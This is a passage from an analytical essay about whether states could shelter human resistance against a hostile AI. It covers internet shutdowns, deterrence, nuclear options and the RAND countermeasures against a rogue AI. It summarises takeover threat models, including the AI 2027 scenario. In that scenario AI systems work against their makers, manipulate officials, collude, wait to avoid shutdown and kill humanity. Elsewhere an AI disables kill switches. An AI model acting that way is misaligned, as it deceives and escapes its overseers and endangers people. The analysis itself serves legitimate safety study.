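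A hostile system would still have thin coverage of these places. In low-income countries, only 57 percent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, and 5G reaches 4 percent of the population. The average mobile broadband subscription there carries 3.4 gigabytes a month, about a sixth of the average in rich countries. A system could follow conversations over such networks but would get little video from them.

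ITU's figures measure people's internet use, but a government can depend on networks much more than its citizens do. A state where most farmers have never been online may still keep its customs, payroll and passport records in one central database.

AI systems are much less evenly spread than internet users. The largest run on specialised chips in data centres, most of them owned by American and Chinese companies. A networked adversary would therefore do most of its computing in a few countries and reach the others by cable and satellite. A host country that cut those links would still have to deal with any programs left on its own machines, but ordinary office computers cannot run the largest models.

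### Disconnecting a country

On September 29, 2025, the Taliban government took Afghanistan off the internet. Belson (2025), in *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*, tracked the shutdown from outside using measurements from the network company Cloudflare. Networks announce to one another which blocks of addresses they serve, and computers whose addresses nobody announces cannot exchange data with the rest of the internet. Afghan networks announced 604 blocks of 256 addresses before the shutdown and 197 twenty minutes into it. Most of those 197 disappeared over the next hour and a half. At the end of the day a few small blocks were still visible, some through Pakistan Telecom and some through an American company.

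The speed is encouraging for a host that wants to shut an adversary out, since two-thirds of the announced addresses went offline in about twenty minutes. But software can copy itself in far less time, and the shutdown would not have stopped programs already on Afghan computers.

The shutdown lasted 48 hours. UNAMA, the United Nations mission in the country, then interviewed 111 people for *Out of reach* (2025). A doctor in Badghis province said that five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital was short of staff and could not call in more doctors. A health worker in Zabul said that three children died because the hospital could not ask their families to fetch blood. Passport offices stopped work because they relied on a central data system.

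The police switched to high-frequency radio and sent messengers on motorcycles. They could still pass on orders, so the state could still have decided whether to shelter someone or arrest them. The AI system could not overhear the messengers, but anyone with a receiver can pick up radio, so it could keep listening to the radio messages unless the police encrypted them well.

The blackout also unsettled the government's supporters. A journalist told UNAMA that some members of the authorities tried to flee and others felt betrayed. Rumours spread that American forces had landed at Bagram air base or that there had been a coup. A government that cuts its networks in a crisis cannot easily explain the decision to its own people, and the Taliban never gave an official reason.

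Iran disconnected twice in 2026, for much longer. Cloudflare (2026) dates the first shutdown to January 8, with a fuller recovery from January 27. The second began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked, and lasted 87 days, with traffic well under 1 percent of its earlier level. Before it ended, SBS (2026) reported that it was already the longest nationwide outage on record, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks. A slow domestic network carried a few basic services, state-controlled news and messaging.

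Unlike the Afghan addresses, most Iranian ones stayed announced throughout. Cloudflare infers that Iran probably filtered its traffic, or let through only approved connections, and left the physical links in place. This method avoids much of the damage to the state because chosen institutions can stay online. It would be a weaker defence against an AI system, which could enter through an approved connection or take over the filtering equipment.

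Even so, the cost was high. At an April meeting of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, a senior member put direct losses at $30 to $40 million a day and indirect damage at $70 to $80 million, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by the fact-checking group Factnameh, estimates the loss at about $40 million a day. It multiplies a daily GDP of $1,016 million by 4 percent, its figure for the digital economy's share, which leaves out shops and factories that merely use the internet. If the chamber's two figures can be added together, the shutdown cost $100 to $120 million a day, about a tenth of the country's output. Over 87 days, that would be about $9 to $10 billion.

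Iran's rulers disconnected most of the population for months during a war and remained in power, so a government can still make decisions during a long shutdown. The shutdown does not show that the government could have managed without its own networks.

Satellite internet may make shutdowns obsolete. Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026) reports that Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said that month that if Starlink spread widely in Iran, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. A host trying to keep out an AI system with access to satellites would face the same problem. It would have to find every terminal on its territory or turn off the power, which would hurt it far more than losing the internet.

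### The case that AI could defeat everyone

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could defeat all of humanity even if they were no cleverer than capable people. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it. Drawing on research by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more servers and multiply further.

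Karnofsky considered that people could defend themselves by finding the servers and switching them off. To prevent this, the systems would need a safe place, which he called a headquarters. Human allies might rent the property for them, or a government might make a deal to help defend it. The headquarters might eventually have enough weapons and allies that others would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

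The headquarters Karnofsky describes would be a sanctuary for AI systems, which would be in the position of insurgents. At this stage they would not control governments and might depend on at least one for protection. States would then have real choices, including whether to shelter the AI systems, and refusing might matter more than anything states could do for human fighters later.

Karnofsky was writing for people who thought only a vastly superior intelligence could be dangerous, so he compared the total numbers and resources of the two sides. He assumed that AI systems around the world would coordinate, and he counted humans as a single side. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect the AI systems to win a war, but it is little help in judging whether some country on the edge of that war would take in refugees.

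*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story with two endings. In the "race" ending, the oversight committee of OpenBrain, the American company leading the field, votes 6 to 4 to keep using a system named Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against its makers. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4.

Agent-5 becomes an adviser to members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, most of whom talk to it for hours every day. By design, the scenario gives it no power to hypnotise people. It lobbies, trades favours and gives better advice than any human could, and it might blackmail an official, but only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it. At the end of 2027 it could perhaps seize power openly, but it waits because people might still manage to shut it down.

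The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own government that the other country is building terrible weapons, and both countries fill special economic zones with robot factories. In 2029 the two governments make peace on terms that the AI systems propose. A jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces both systems. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but its real goals are a compromise between those of the two AI systems.

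By 2030, human leaders lead in name only, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build on land where people live. In mid-2030, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines.

Agent-5 goes from reading networks to controlling the government mainly by being useful. Members of Congress invite it in, so it does not need to hack Congress. This suggests that a state's dependence on a foreign AI system may be a better measure of whether it has lost control than the security of its networks.

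The story covers other countries only briefly. European leaders and several other governments demand a pause in 2027. Later, new robot zones open around the world without much difficulty because early investors have become trillionaires. No government in this ending refuses the zones or shelters anyone, so the story illustrates how every refuge might disappear but does not test whether one would survive.

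### Buterin's three conditions

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, considers the scenario lopsided because the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they were. He argues that if the strongest system can cover prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install air filters and sensors in buildings.

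Buterin concentrates on the biological attack. Better air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce the spread of an airborne disease about eighteenfold, enough to stop measles. Buterin still expects such an attack to harm people, but he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly discourage an AI already in a powerful position from trying it.

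These defences would save more than a few hobbyists only under three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. It must not control what people see and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks local security could go either way, depending on whether governments in the next few years all buy from one supplier, such as the data company Palantir, or combine local and open-source technology. Abram Demski raised a difficulty in a comment on Kokotajlo's repost of the essay, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). The best AI systems in the story are allies and supply all the defensive technology, so they could produce poor versions of whatever would stop them. A country that bought its air defence or police software from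 such a source might lose the ability to shelter anyone years before a war began.

Buterin acknowledges that many security experts disagree with him about hacking. He expects defence to win eventually because programmers will be able to use AI tools to find and remove flaws before they release their software. He accepts that in the short term, if only the attacker had a superhuman tool, it would find many holes.

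His long-term equilibrium may come last to the states likely to shelter resistance. After someone finds a flaw, a programmer has to write a fix and every user has to install it. A poor government with old machines and few technicians will be slow to install fixes. Such a government also has less to lose from a cyberattack if its police can work by radio and messenger, as the Afghan police did.

The number of countries also matters, because the adversary has to succeed in every one of them to leave human resistance without a host. Suppose that each of 190 countries had a 5 percent chance of withstanding the attack. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.95^190, or more than 99.9 percent. If they all used the same software and either all survived or all failed together, it would be 5 percent. The real probability depends on how alike their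 systems are, and governments around the world buy phones, operating systems and network equipment from a small number of companies.

Buterin proposes countering propaganda with a more fragmented internet and personal AI assistants that are loyal to their users. Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI system loyal to anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, asked in the same comments why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis if defensive AI tends to arrive first. Buterin also suggests a more modest version, in which politicians, civil servants and other direct decision makers get good protection. That would be enough to keep a host government free to choose, but it requires a trustworthy assistant nearly as capable as the adversary.

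### Whether France would have to win

Kokotajlo accepted that the three conditions might prevent a sudden, total victory, but denied that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war. For example, even if France had a power grid and networks that resisted superhuman hacking, it would still have to beat an enormous army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories.

This is a stricter test than Pakistan faced, since Pakistan never needed to defeat either superpower to keep its refuge open. France might also shelter resistance without being able to defeat Consensus-1, if Consensus-1 would lose more by attacking France than by tolerating the fighters. Buterin's point about partial failure supports this possibility.

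Unlike Moscow and Washington, the story's Consensus-1 needs more and more land for its factories, and its army grows while France's stays roughly the same size. An attack that did not look worthwhile in 2029 might look worthwhile a year later. Resistance to hacking would then give fighters time, but that would help only if they could weaken the adversary before the time ran out. France also has nuclear weapons, which complicate the comparison and are discussed in "Whether nuclear weapons would protect a state that sheltered resistance".

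Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, suggested that Buterin's condition of local security already answers Kokotajlo. The American government may want several companies to supply its military, so a single system might not command even the whole of that military. But Finnveden doubted that this would be enough, because the different systems might all be misaligned and collude. Kokotajlo doubted that the United States would accept the delay involved while it was racing China.

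### Not knowing who is attacking

A government may still be able to make decisions without knowing what it is deciding about. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. About 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former American officials and most of the rest analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council, the body that advises the American president on such crises.

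In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it and were spreading through global networks and taking over factories.

In all four runs, players argued about whether China was behind the attack. They saw the most effective responses to a Chinese attack and to a rogue AI as mutually exclusive. If China had done it, they wanted to act quickly to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that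 might be compromised.

In the second half, all four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they could not trust the channels they needed to coordinate with allies. Every group wanted a back channel to China set up in advance.

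The organisers told the players who was responsible after one simulated week, so the exercise does not show how long real officials would take to find out. All the players represented the United States, which has more intelligence analysts than almost any other country, so a smaller state would probably do worse.

The attribution problem also makes it harder for an AI system to pressure a host government. Punishment changes a government's behaviour only if the government knows who is punishing it and what it has to do to make it stop. If Pakistan's power grid had failed without explanation in 1985, its generals would have had no reason to connect the failure with their support for the mujahideen. An AI system that wanted a host to expel fighters would have to reveal itself to at least a few leaders. Those leaders could then warn others, disconnect their networks or seek allies.

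A hidden adversary could still do great damage by falsely persuading a host that a neighbouring state was responsible for an attack, which might lead the two to fight each other. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do something similar in *AI 2027* when each exaggerates the other country's weapons. But setting two governments against each other does not close a refuge, and a host at war might welcome experienced fighters.

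### The host's choice with one AI

Suppose one AI system has revealed itself and demands that a government expel the fighters it shelters. Let B be 10 and R be 2, as in the earlier illustration of Pakistan and the Taliban. That refuge survived even though detection was certain, because C was only 6.

Now suppose the AI system can read almost every message, so p is 0.95. The host gives the fighters up when 0.95 × C + 2 is more than 10, or when C is above about 8.4. The system therefore needs to punish only somewhat harder than Washington did. It could probably do so by repeatedly shutting down a national power grid or payment system, as long as the country could not repair or isolate it.

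The system could also leave C at zero and offer a reward worth more than 10. A new medicine, a large sum of money or protection from a rival might be enough. Offering a reward would often be safer, since a government that has suffered no harm has less reason to disconnect and warn its neighbours.

Disconnecting its networks would make it somewhat easier for the host to refuse. Suppose C is 20, so the right-hand side is 0.95 × 20 + 2 = 21 and the host complies. If cutting its networks and using couriers lowered p to 0.3, the right-hand side would fall to 8. The host would then shelter the fighters as long as its losses from disconnection were less than 2. Iran lost perhaps a tenth of its output on each day it was cut off. Few governments would accept that for long to protect foreign fighters, though they might if the fighters were their own citizens.

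These numbers are invented, but they show where the original argument is strong. A single AI system that could detect nearly everything and punish or pay governments heavily would not need to control them, because most would choose to close the refuge, as the Shah did in 1975.

### When obedience buys nothing

So far the rule has assumed that a host which complies escapes punishment and receives its reward. An AI system might do neither. Let q be the chance that it harms the host anyway after the host has complied, and s the chance that it pays what it promised. The host now compares two dangers, and the rule becomes:

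Shelter the insurgents if B > (p − q) × C + (s × R)

Suppose p is 0.95, C is 100 and R is 15. If the host trusts the system completely, q is 0 and s is 1. The right-hand side is then 110, far above the benefit of 10, so the host complies. If the host expects an attack whether or not it complies, q is also 0.95 and s is 0. The right-hand side is then zero, so any benefit is a reason to shelter the fighters. The benefit would probably be larger too, because a government that expected an attack would want allies.

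Complete distrust is a demanding condition. If the host puts q at 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.15 × 100, or 15, and the host still complies. It shelters the fighters only when q is above 0.85, or above 0.45 if the punishment is 20 instead of 100. The worse the threatened punishment, the more certain a government has to be of betrayal before it will shelter the fighters, so frightened leaders may obey a system they do not trust.

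The timing also favours obedience. If the system would punish defiance this week and betray obedient states in five years, a government might comply even if it were sure the system planned to betray it, because it would gain five years in which something might prevent the betrayal.

Evidence from war suggests that an attacker can hurt itself by refusing to spare those who give in. In June 1941 the German high command ordered its troops to shoot captured Soviet political commissars, the Communist Party officials attached to military units. German field commanders complained that the order made Soviet troops fight harder, and Hitler suspended it in May 1942. Unlike the commissars, however, governments dealing with an AI system might not know what would happen to them if they gave in.

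Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, argued that humans can never make a genuine deal with a superintelligence because they can neither enforce it nor check that it is real. He said any checking tools the system gave them would have defects they could not see. Tom Davidson was more hopeful about deals with AI systems, and the section "Several rival AI systems as patrons of human groups" covers that dispute. The unverifiable promise here is made by the punisher, the AI system, rather than by the host as in Schultz's enforcement problem.

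If Ruthenis is right, well-informed governments should put q very high from the start, and sheltering resistance should look rational. In *AI 2027*, governments instead lower their estimate of q while the real danger stays the same. Inspectors watch as Consensus-1 replaces Agent-5, diseases disappear and poverty ends, and people grow more confident with every week that passes without treachery.

A system can make its promises believable by keeping them for as long as it needs to. But attacking one obedient country would warn all the others, so it would have good reason to betray them all at the same time.

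## Whether nuclear weapons would protect a state that sheltered resistance

A government that refuses to hand over fighters needs some way to deter an attack. Nuclear weapons might provide one, and the Taliban sheltered for twenty years in Pakistan, a nuclear power. But the mujahideen had earlier found refuge there without the protection of a nuclear arsenal, since Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, nine years after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan.

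### What Pakistan's weapons protected

Pakistan worked on a bomb in secret throughout the Soviet war, and by the late 1980s American officials suspected that it could assemble one quickly. Soviet planners may have taken this into account towards the end. But in 1980 Pakistan had no bomb, and Moscow held back mainly because it risked a wider war with Pakistan's American backers. Washington made its support visible in 1981 with a $3.2 billion aid package and the sale of F-16 fighters.

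The Soviet Union did not send an army into Pakistan, but it and its Afghan allies made smaller attacks for years despite American support for Pakistan. Soviet and Afghan aircraft bombed places near the border, and agents of the Afghan secret police set off bombs in Pakistani cities, killing hundreds of people. In August 1988 a Pakistani F-16 shot down a Soviet pilot, Alexander Rutskoi.

The United States behaved in much the same way after 2001, when Pakistan did have the bomb. It carried out more than 400 drone strikes there between 2004 and 2018, but these are weak evidence about deterrence because Pakistani leaders privately agreed to some of them. Ground raids are better evidence. When American commandos attacked a village in South Waziristan in September 2008, Pakistan protested so strongly that the United States shelved plans for more such raids. The United States still sent special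 forces to Abbottabad in 2011 without asking Pakistan, which responded with ordinary leverage by sending American military trainers home. It used ordinary leverage again that November, closing the supply route to Afghanistan for seven months after American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post.

On May 7, 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, Indian forces struck nine sites that India said militant groups were using. Some were in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. The two countries then attacked each other's air bases with missiles and drones until a ceasefire on May 10. India accepted a real risk of nuclear war to hit these sites, but it did not try to occupy Pakistani territory.

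In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), political scientist James Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, a war between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. He says conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, but it is fairly secure against invasion because Kim Jong Un cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him.

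By the same reasoning, Pakistan's generals would take very large risks to save the Pakistani state and much smaller ones to save a training camp. Their nuclear weapons protected the state's survival but not individual camps. That still helped the Taliban a great deal. After an American drone killed their leader, Akhtar Mansour, in Baluchistan in May 2016, they named a successor within days.

An AI adversary might go beyond occasional strikes and kill the fighters in a nuclear-armed host state camp by camp, while leaving the state's government and borders alone. If it could find them all, the refuge would be gone even though nuclear deterrence had worked as it did for Pakistan.

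Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so few hosts would have even this protection. The earlier illustration gave each of 190 countries an independent 5 percent chance of withstanding the adversary's attack on its networks and leaders. If each of the nine nuclear states has the same chance, the probability that at least one withstands the attack is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37 percent. The real odds could be better, because nuclear states guard their systems more carefully than most, or worse, because they include the countries that build the leading AI systems.

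### What an AI would have to lose

A state can deter an attack by threatening retaliation only if the adversary values something the state can find and hit, believes the threat, and cannot disable the state's weapons first. Strategists could usually assume that an adversary valued something because every government has cities and leaders it wants to keep, but an AI system might care about neither.

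In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that deterrence might make no sense against a powerful AI outside human control. Deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and they think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to have those incentives. Sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect once the AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computers or energy.

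The argument combines a claim about how such a system would make decisions with a claim about how safe it would be. The first claim is weaker. An AI that could plan a war against humanity would have to weigh costs constantly, if only to choose when to attack. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-5 does this when it waits to seize power. There is also some experimental evidence that existing systems can reason about threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put leading AI models through simulated nuclear crises and found that they reasoned in sophisticated ways. But the models were playing governments and took on those governments' goals, so we can learn little from the experiment about what an AI would want to protect for itself.

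The claim about safety is stronger, but it depends on timing. An AI system could store the file that defines it on disks in thousands of places, so no enemy could be confident of destroying every copy. But to run, the system needs chips, electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and until robots can supply all of these it also needs people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the usual reason to expect a misaligned system to gather resources, which is that they are useful for almost any goal. Any power stations and data centres it gathered could be lost in a nuclear attack.

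A retaliating state therefore cannot credibly threaten to destroy the AI, but it may be able to threaten to reduce the AI's resources and slow it down. How much that matters depends on the AI's opponents. If human enemies could still recover, or a rival AI were close behind, it might not be able to risk losing a tenth of its computing power, but with no serious opponents it could rebuild.

*More thoughts on the human AGI war* proposes deterring an AI by threatening something it is known to want above all else, such as its own survival. The paper considers an objection from people who expect AI to be catastrophic. They argue that if people knew how to give an AI such a preference, they could simply give it a preference for not killing humans. This is a good objection to any plan that involves installing the preference, but it is weaker against threatening data centres, which the AI would need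 whatever its makers did.

People could also threaten to switch the system off. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* proposes kill switches as leverage over a network of escaped agents, in a scenario where the AI has decided that designing its own successor is too risky. This threat would be far more credible than a nuclear one because carrying it out would not kill millions of people. But the AI would have good reason to find and disable the switches first, and a country sheltering resistance might have no switch for machines in places like Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

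Defences can also deter an attack by making it likely to fail. The air filters and infection sensors that Vitalik Buterin proposes could raise the odds that a biological attack would partly fail. Such defences can deter even if the defender has no target to retaliate against and nobody believes it would start a nuclear war. The adversary could still wait until it is strong enough to survive a failed attack, as it could with France's resistance to hacking.

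### Where the warheads would land

AI hardware is easier to find than most military targets. Another chapter in the Perry World House volume describes a concentrated supply chain, with chips designed by companies such as Nvidia, factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and essential machinery from the Netherlands. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. It is much harder to tell what a cluster is doing, and one country may operate a data centre on another's territory. A retaliating state might therefore know where the world's computing power was but not which part the adversary was using.

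A nuclear-armed state that sheltered resistance might also be unable to reach the AI's infrastructure. The longest-range missile Pakistan has tested flies about 2,750 kilometres, far enough to hit any part of India and some of the Gulf, but not Taiwan, the Netherlands or the United States. France could reach all of them from its submarines. But the targets would be in countries whose people had probably not chosen the war and might be resisting the same AI. The data centres of Loudoun County, Virginia, for example, are on the edge of the Washington area.

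Nuclear weapons would be less likely to deter an AI that didn't care about the cities they could destroy. As a rough rule, an attacker holds back if r × L > G, where r is the chance that retaliation gets through, L is the harm it would do to the attacker, and G is what the attacker would gain by removing the host. Suppose that G is 10. A human government might put the loss of one of its cities at 1,000, so a chance of successful retaliation just above 1 percent would be enough to stop it. An AI that cared nothing for the city and expected to lose a small share of its chips might put L at 20, so it would hold back only if retaliation were more than 50 percent likely to succeed. These figures are invented, but a state that can deter the United States with a handful of surviving missiles could easily fail to deter an AI with the same number.

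The harm to people, by contrast, would be nearly certain. Blast and fallout would hit people living near the data centres, and smoke from burning cities might cool the climate and ruin harvests far away. A food shortage would not affect the data centres themselves. An AI that knew this might doubt that the host would ever fire, and one that wanted fewer people might even welcome a strike.

Nuclear weapons can protect a host state while the adversary still has to act through people who fear retaliation, even if the adversary itself does not. An AI system that only advised the American government, for example, would have to persuade officials to attack a nuclear-armed state, and those officials would fear losing Washington and New York. That protection would last until the system could give orders to the forces directly.

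### An attack on the AI's machines everywhere

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do quickly and on its own against a hostile AI that had already spread worldwide. He deliberately leaves out deterring or coercing the AI. His results still bear on deterrence, because a threat to destroy an adversary's machines depends on the ability to carry it out, and a state sheltering human resistance is unlikely to have more options than the United States.

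The first option is to explode nuclear warheads above the atmosphere. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy connected electronics. The fast part of the pulse can reach about 50,000 volts per metre at ground level, enough to put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. Raising the warhead's yield hardly increases this peak. Detonating it higher spreads the pulse over a larger area but weakens it.

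A single burst at an altitude below 100 kilometres could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the electromagnetic field would exceed three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000, an area the size of South Korea. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 warheads at 100,000 square kilometres each. The attacker would also have to wait an unknown time between detonations for the atmosphere to recover.

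By most estimates, Pakistan has about 170 warheads and North Korea perhaps 50. Pakistan's whole arsenal would therefore just about cover a tenth of the world's land, if Pakistan had missiles with enough range.

The effect on the AI is also uncertain. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the field about tenfold, and concrete and masonry also give some protection, so large computing centres might survive a pulse that destroyed less sheltered equipment. Longer wires pick up more energy, so power lines would be among the most exposed equipment. Cutting the power might still stop the AI, but it would also shut down hospitals, water pumps and the communications people would need to fight it. Vermeer adds that other nuclear states would probably mistake the launches for a first strike and might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He thinks the method is unlikely to work on a global scale.

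His second option is to shut down the internet, which would contain the AI without destroying it. One way is to withdraw the address announcements that make networks reachable, as happened in Afghanistan in 2025. Doing this worldwide would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States. Another way is to shut down the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most name lookups would fail after about a day as stored copies expired. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so the shutdown might harm people more than the AI.

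Physically disconnecting the internet would mean attacking more than a thousand exchange points, where networks connect, and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but data would still move through satellites and private cables. A host state that disconnected the world to weaken an adversary would also lose its own means of calling for help.

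The third option is to release other AI programs against the hostile one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves across the computers the hostile system uses and take up their capacity, and "hunter/killer" programs, which would find the system and delete it. A hunter's makers could give it entire data centres, while its target might have to steal computing power. But a program restricted enough to be safe may lose to an opponent with no restrictions. Vermeer considers such programs more promising than the other options but highly speculative. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore essential.

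His paper covers only methods that the United States could use alone, at short notice and worldwide. It leaves open what many governments could do by cutting power to particular data centres under a prior agreement. Such an agreement would be a better threat than most nuclear arsenals because it would hurt the AI without provoking a nuclear war, but it would require the cooperation of the countries hosting the data centres.

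### A threat the AI believes

An adversary is unlikely to believe that a government would start a nuclear war over a few hundred foreign fighters, though it might well believe that a government about to lose its country would. An AI could exploit this by never plainly threatening the host state's survival. It could bribe a minister, kill a commander, take over a port through a front company, and stop whenever the leadership became alarmed.

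The AI could also hide its role in an attack. Generous and colleagues note that a state attacking the United States with nuclear weapons cannot expect to get away with it, because satellites detect launches and laboratories can examine the debris. But AI might make possible cyberattacks or slow-acting biological weapons that nobody could trace. Players in the crisis exercise run by Smith and colleagues had trouble telling a rogue AI from China. A nuclear-armed host in the same position would have to decide whether to retaliate against a neighbour that might be innocent.

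An AI that read the leaders' private messages could also often tell when they were bluffing. Leaders could partly avoid this by leaving the decision to fire open. Fearon observes that no computer could predict a general's plan of attack if the general chose it by tossing a coin in private. Similarly, a government that did not know whether it would fire could not reveal the answer. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed much of the theory of deterrence, called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It works only on an adversary that would lose a lot if the weapons were fired.

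A government might instead fully automate the decision to launch. *AI Arms and Influence* cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems were more credible because humans had less control over them. The Soviet Union built a similar system, known as the "dead hand", to ensure that its missiles would launch even if an attack had killed its leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A small state sheltering resistance to an AI would be in that position.

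Automating nuclear launches would be a bad choice for such a state. The adversary is expert at breaking into computers, and a machine that launches missiles without human approval is the one it would most like to control. The Soviet dead hand launch system was also designed to respond to nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so it would not have responded if an attacker had spread a slow epidemic or bribed the cabinet.

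### Whether the weapons would survive a first strike

Scholars disagree about whether AI could make it possible to destroy or disable a country's nuclear weapons before it used them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could endanger the forces a country keeps for retaliation. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about the subject in *Foreign Affairs*, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state able to disarm its adversaries in this way could threaten and dominate them as no other state could. They treated it as an open question whether AI would provide that ability.

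Fearon thinks a successful disarming strike is very unlikely. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, lorry-mounted missiles, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. He cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensors' readings may be too hard for any computer, and that a defender can make it harder with cheap decoys. Fearon also doubts that missile defence could stop the weapons that survived. If smugglers can bring large quantities of drugs into a country, a state might hide small nuclear devices there too.

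Some arithmetic supports Fearon when the attacker is human. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, and on average two or three would survive. No sane president would accept a 92 percent chance of losing at least one city. An AI that expected two or three warheads to destroy a few of its data centres might accept that loss, even if it were no more likely than the president to destroy every launcher.

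Fearon's arguments about cyberattack also apply less well to an AI acting for itself. He says he has no considered view about artificial entities with their own agency. To stop an attacker from breaking into the systems that control nuclear weapons, he recommends disconnecting them from all outside networks. But he is not sure anything could be done if the AI identified the people who operate those systems, or the country's leaders, and brainwashed or extorted them. An adversary that controlled the host's president would not need to find the country's submarines to prevent retaliation.

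States also need time to adapt their nuclear forces. The largest powers could hide missile submarines from better sensors by moving them into inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. Smaller states have fewer such options, and even rich ones are slow. Generous and colleagues point out that American shipbuilders began the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and are due to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. They doubt that a country could keep ahead of an adversary whose weapons research had been greatly accelerated by AI. They suggest preparing many different means of attack instead, so that no single breakthrough would defeat them all, but warn that this could start an arms race.

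An AI might only need to disable the weapons for a few hours. Fearon expects the effect of most cyberattacks on nuclear forces to be temporary, so an attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government. An AI with an army of machines near the border might do either before the weapons worked again. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike, even if unfounded, can make governments quick to fire in a crisis. A state sheltering human resistance would have more reason than most to fear a first strike.

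### Who decides to launch

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements supporting human control of nuclear weapons by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. In February 2026, for example, India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". The list has no statement from Israel or North Korea.

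The promises of human control are vague and differ in wording, and the nuclear powers are not negotiating how to apply or enforce them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also finds a lack of agreement on basic terms, including what counts as human control. A government might use the term whether a person must approve an attack before it happens ("in the loop") or can only step in to stop one ("on the loop").

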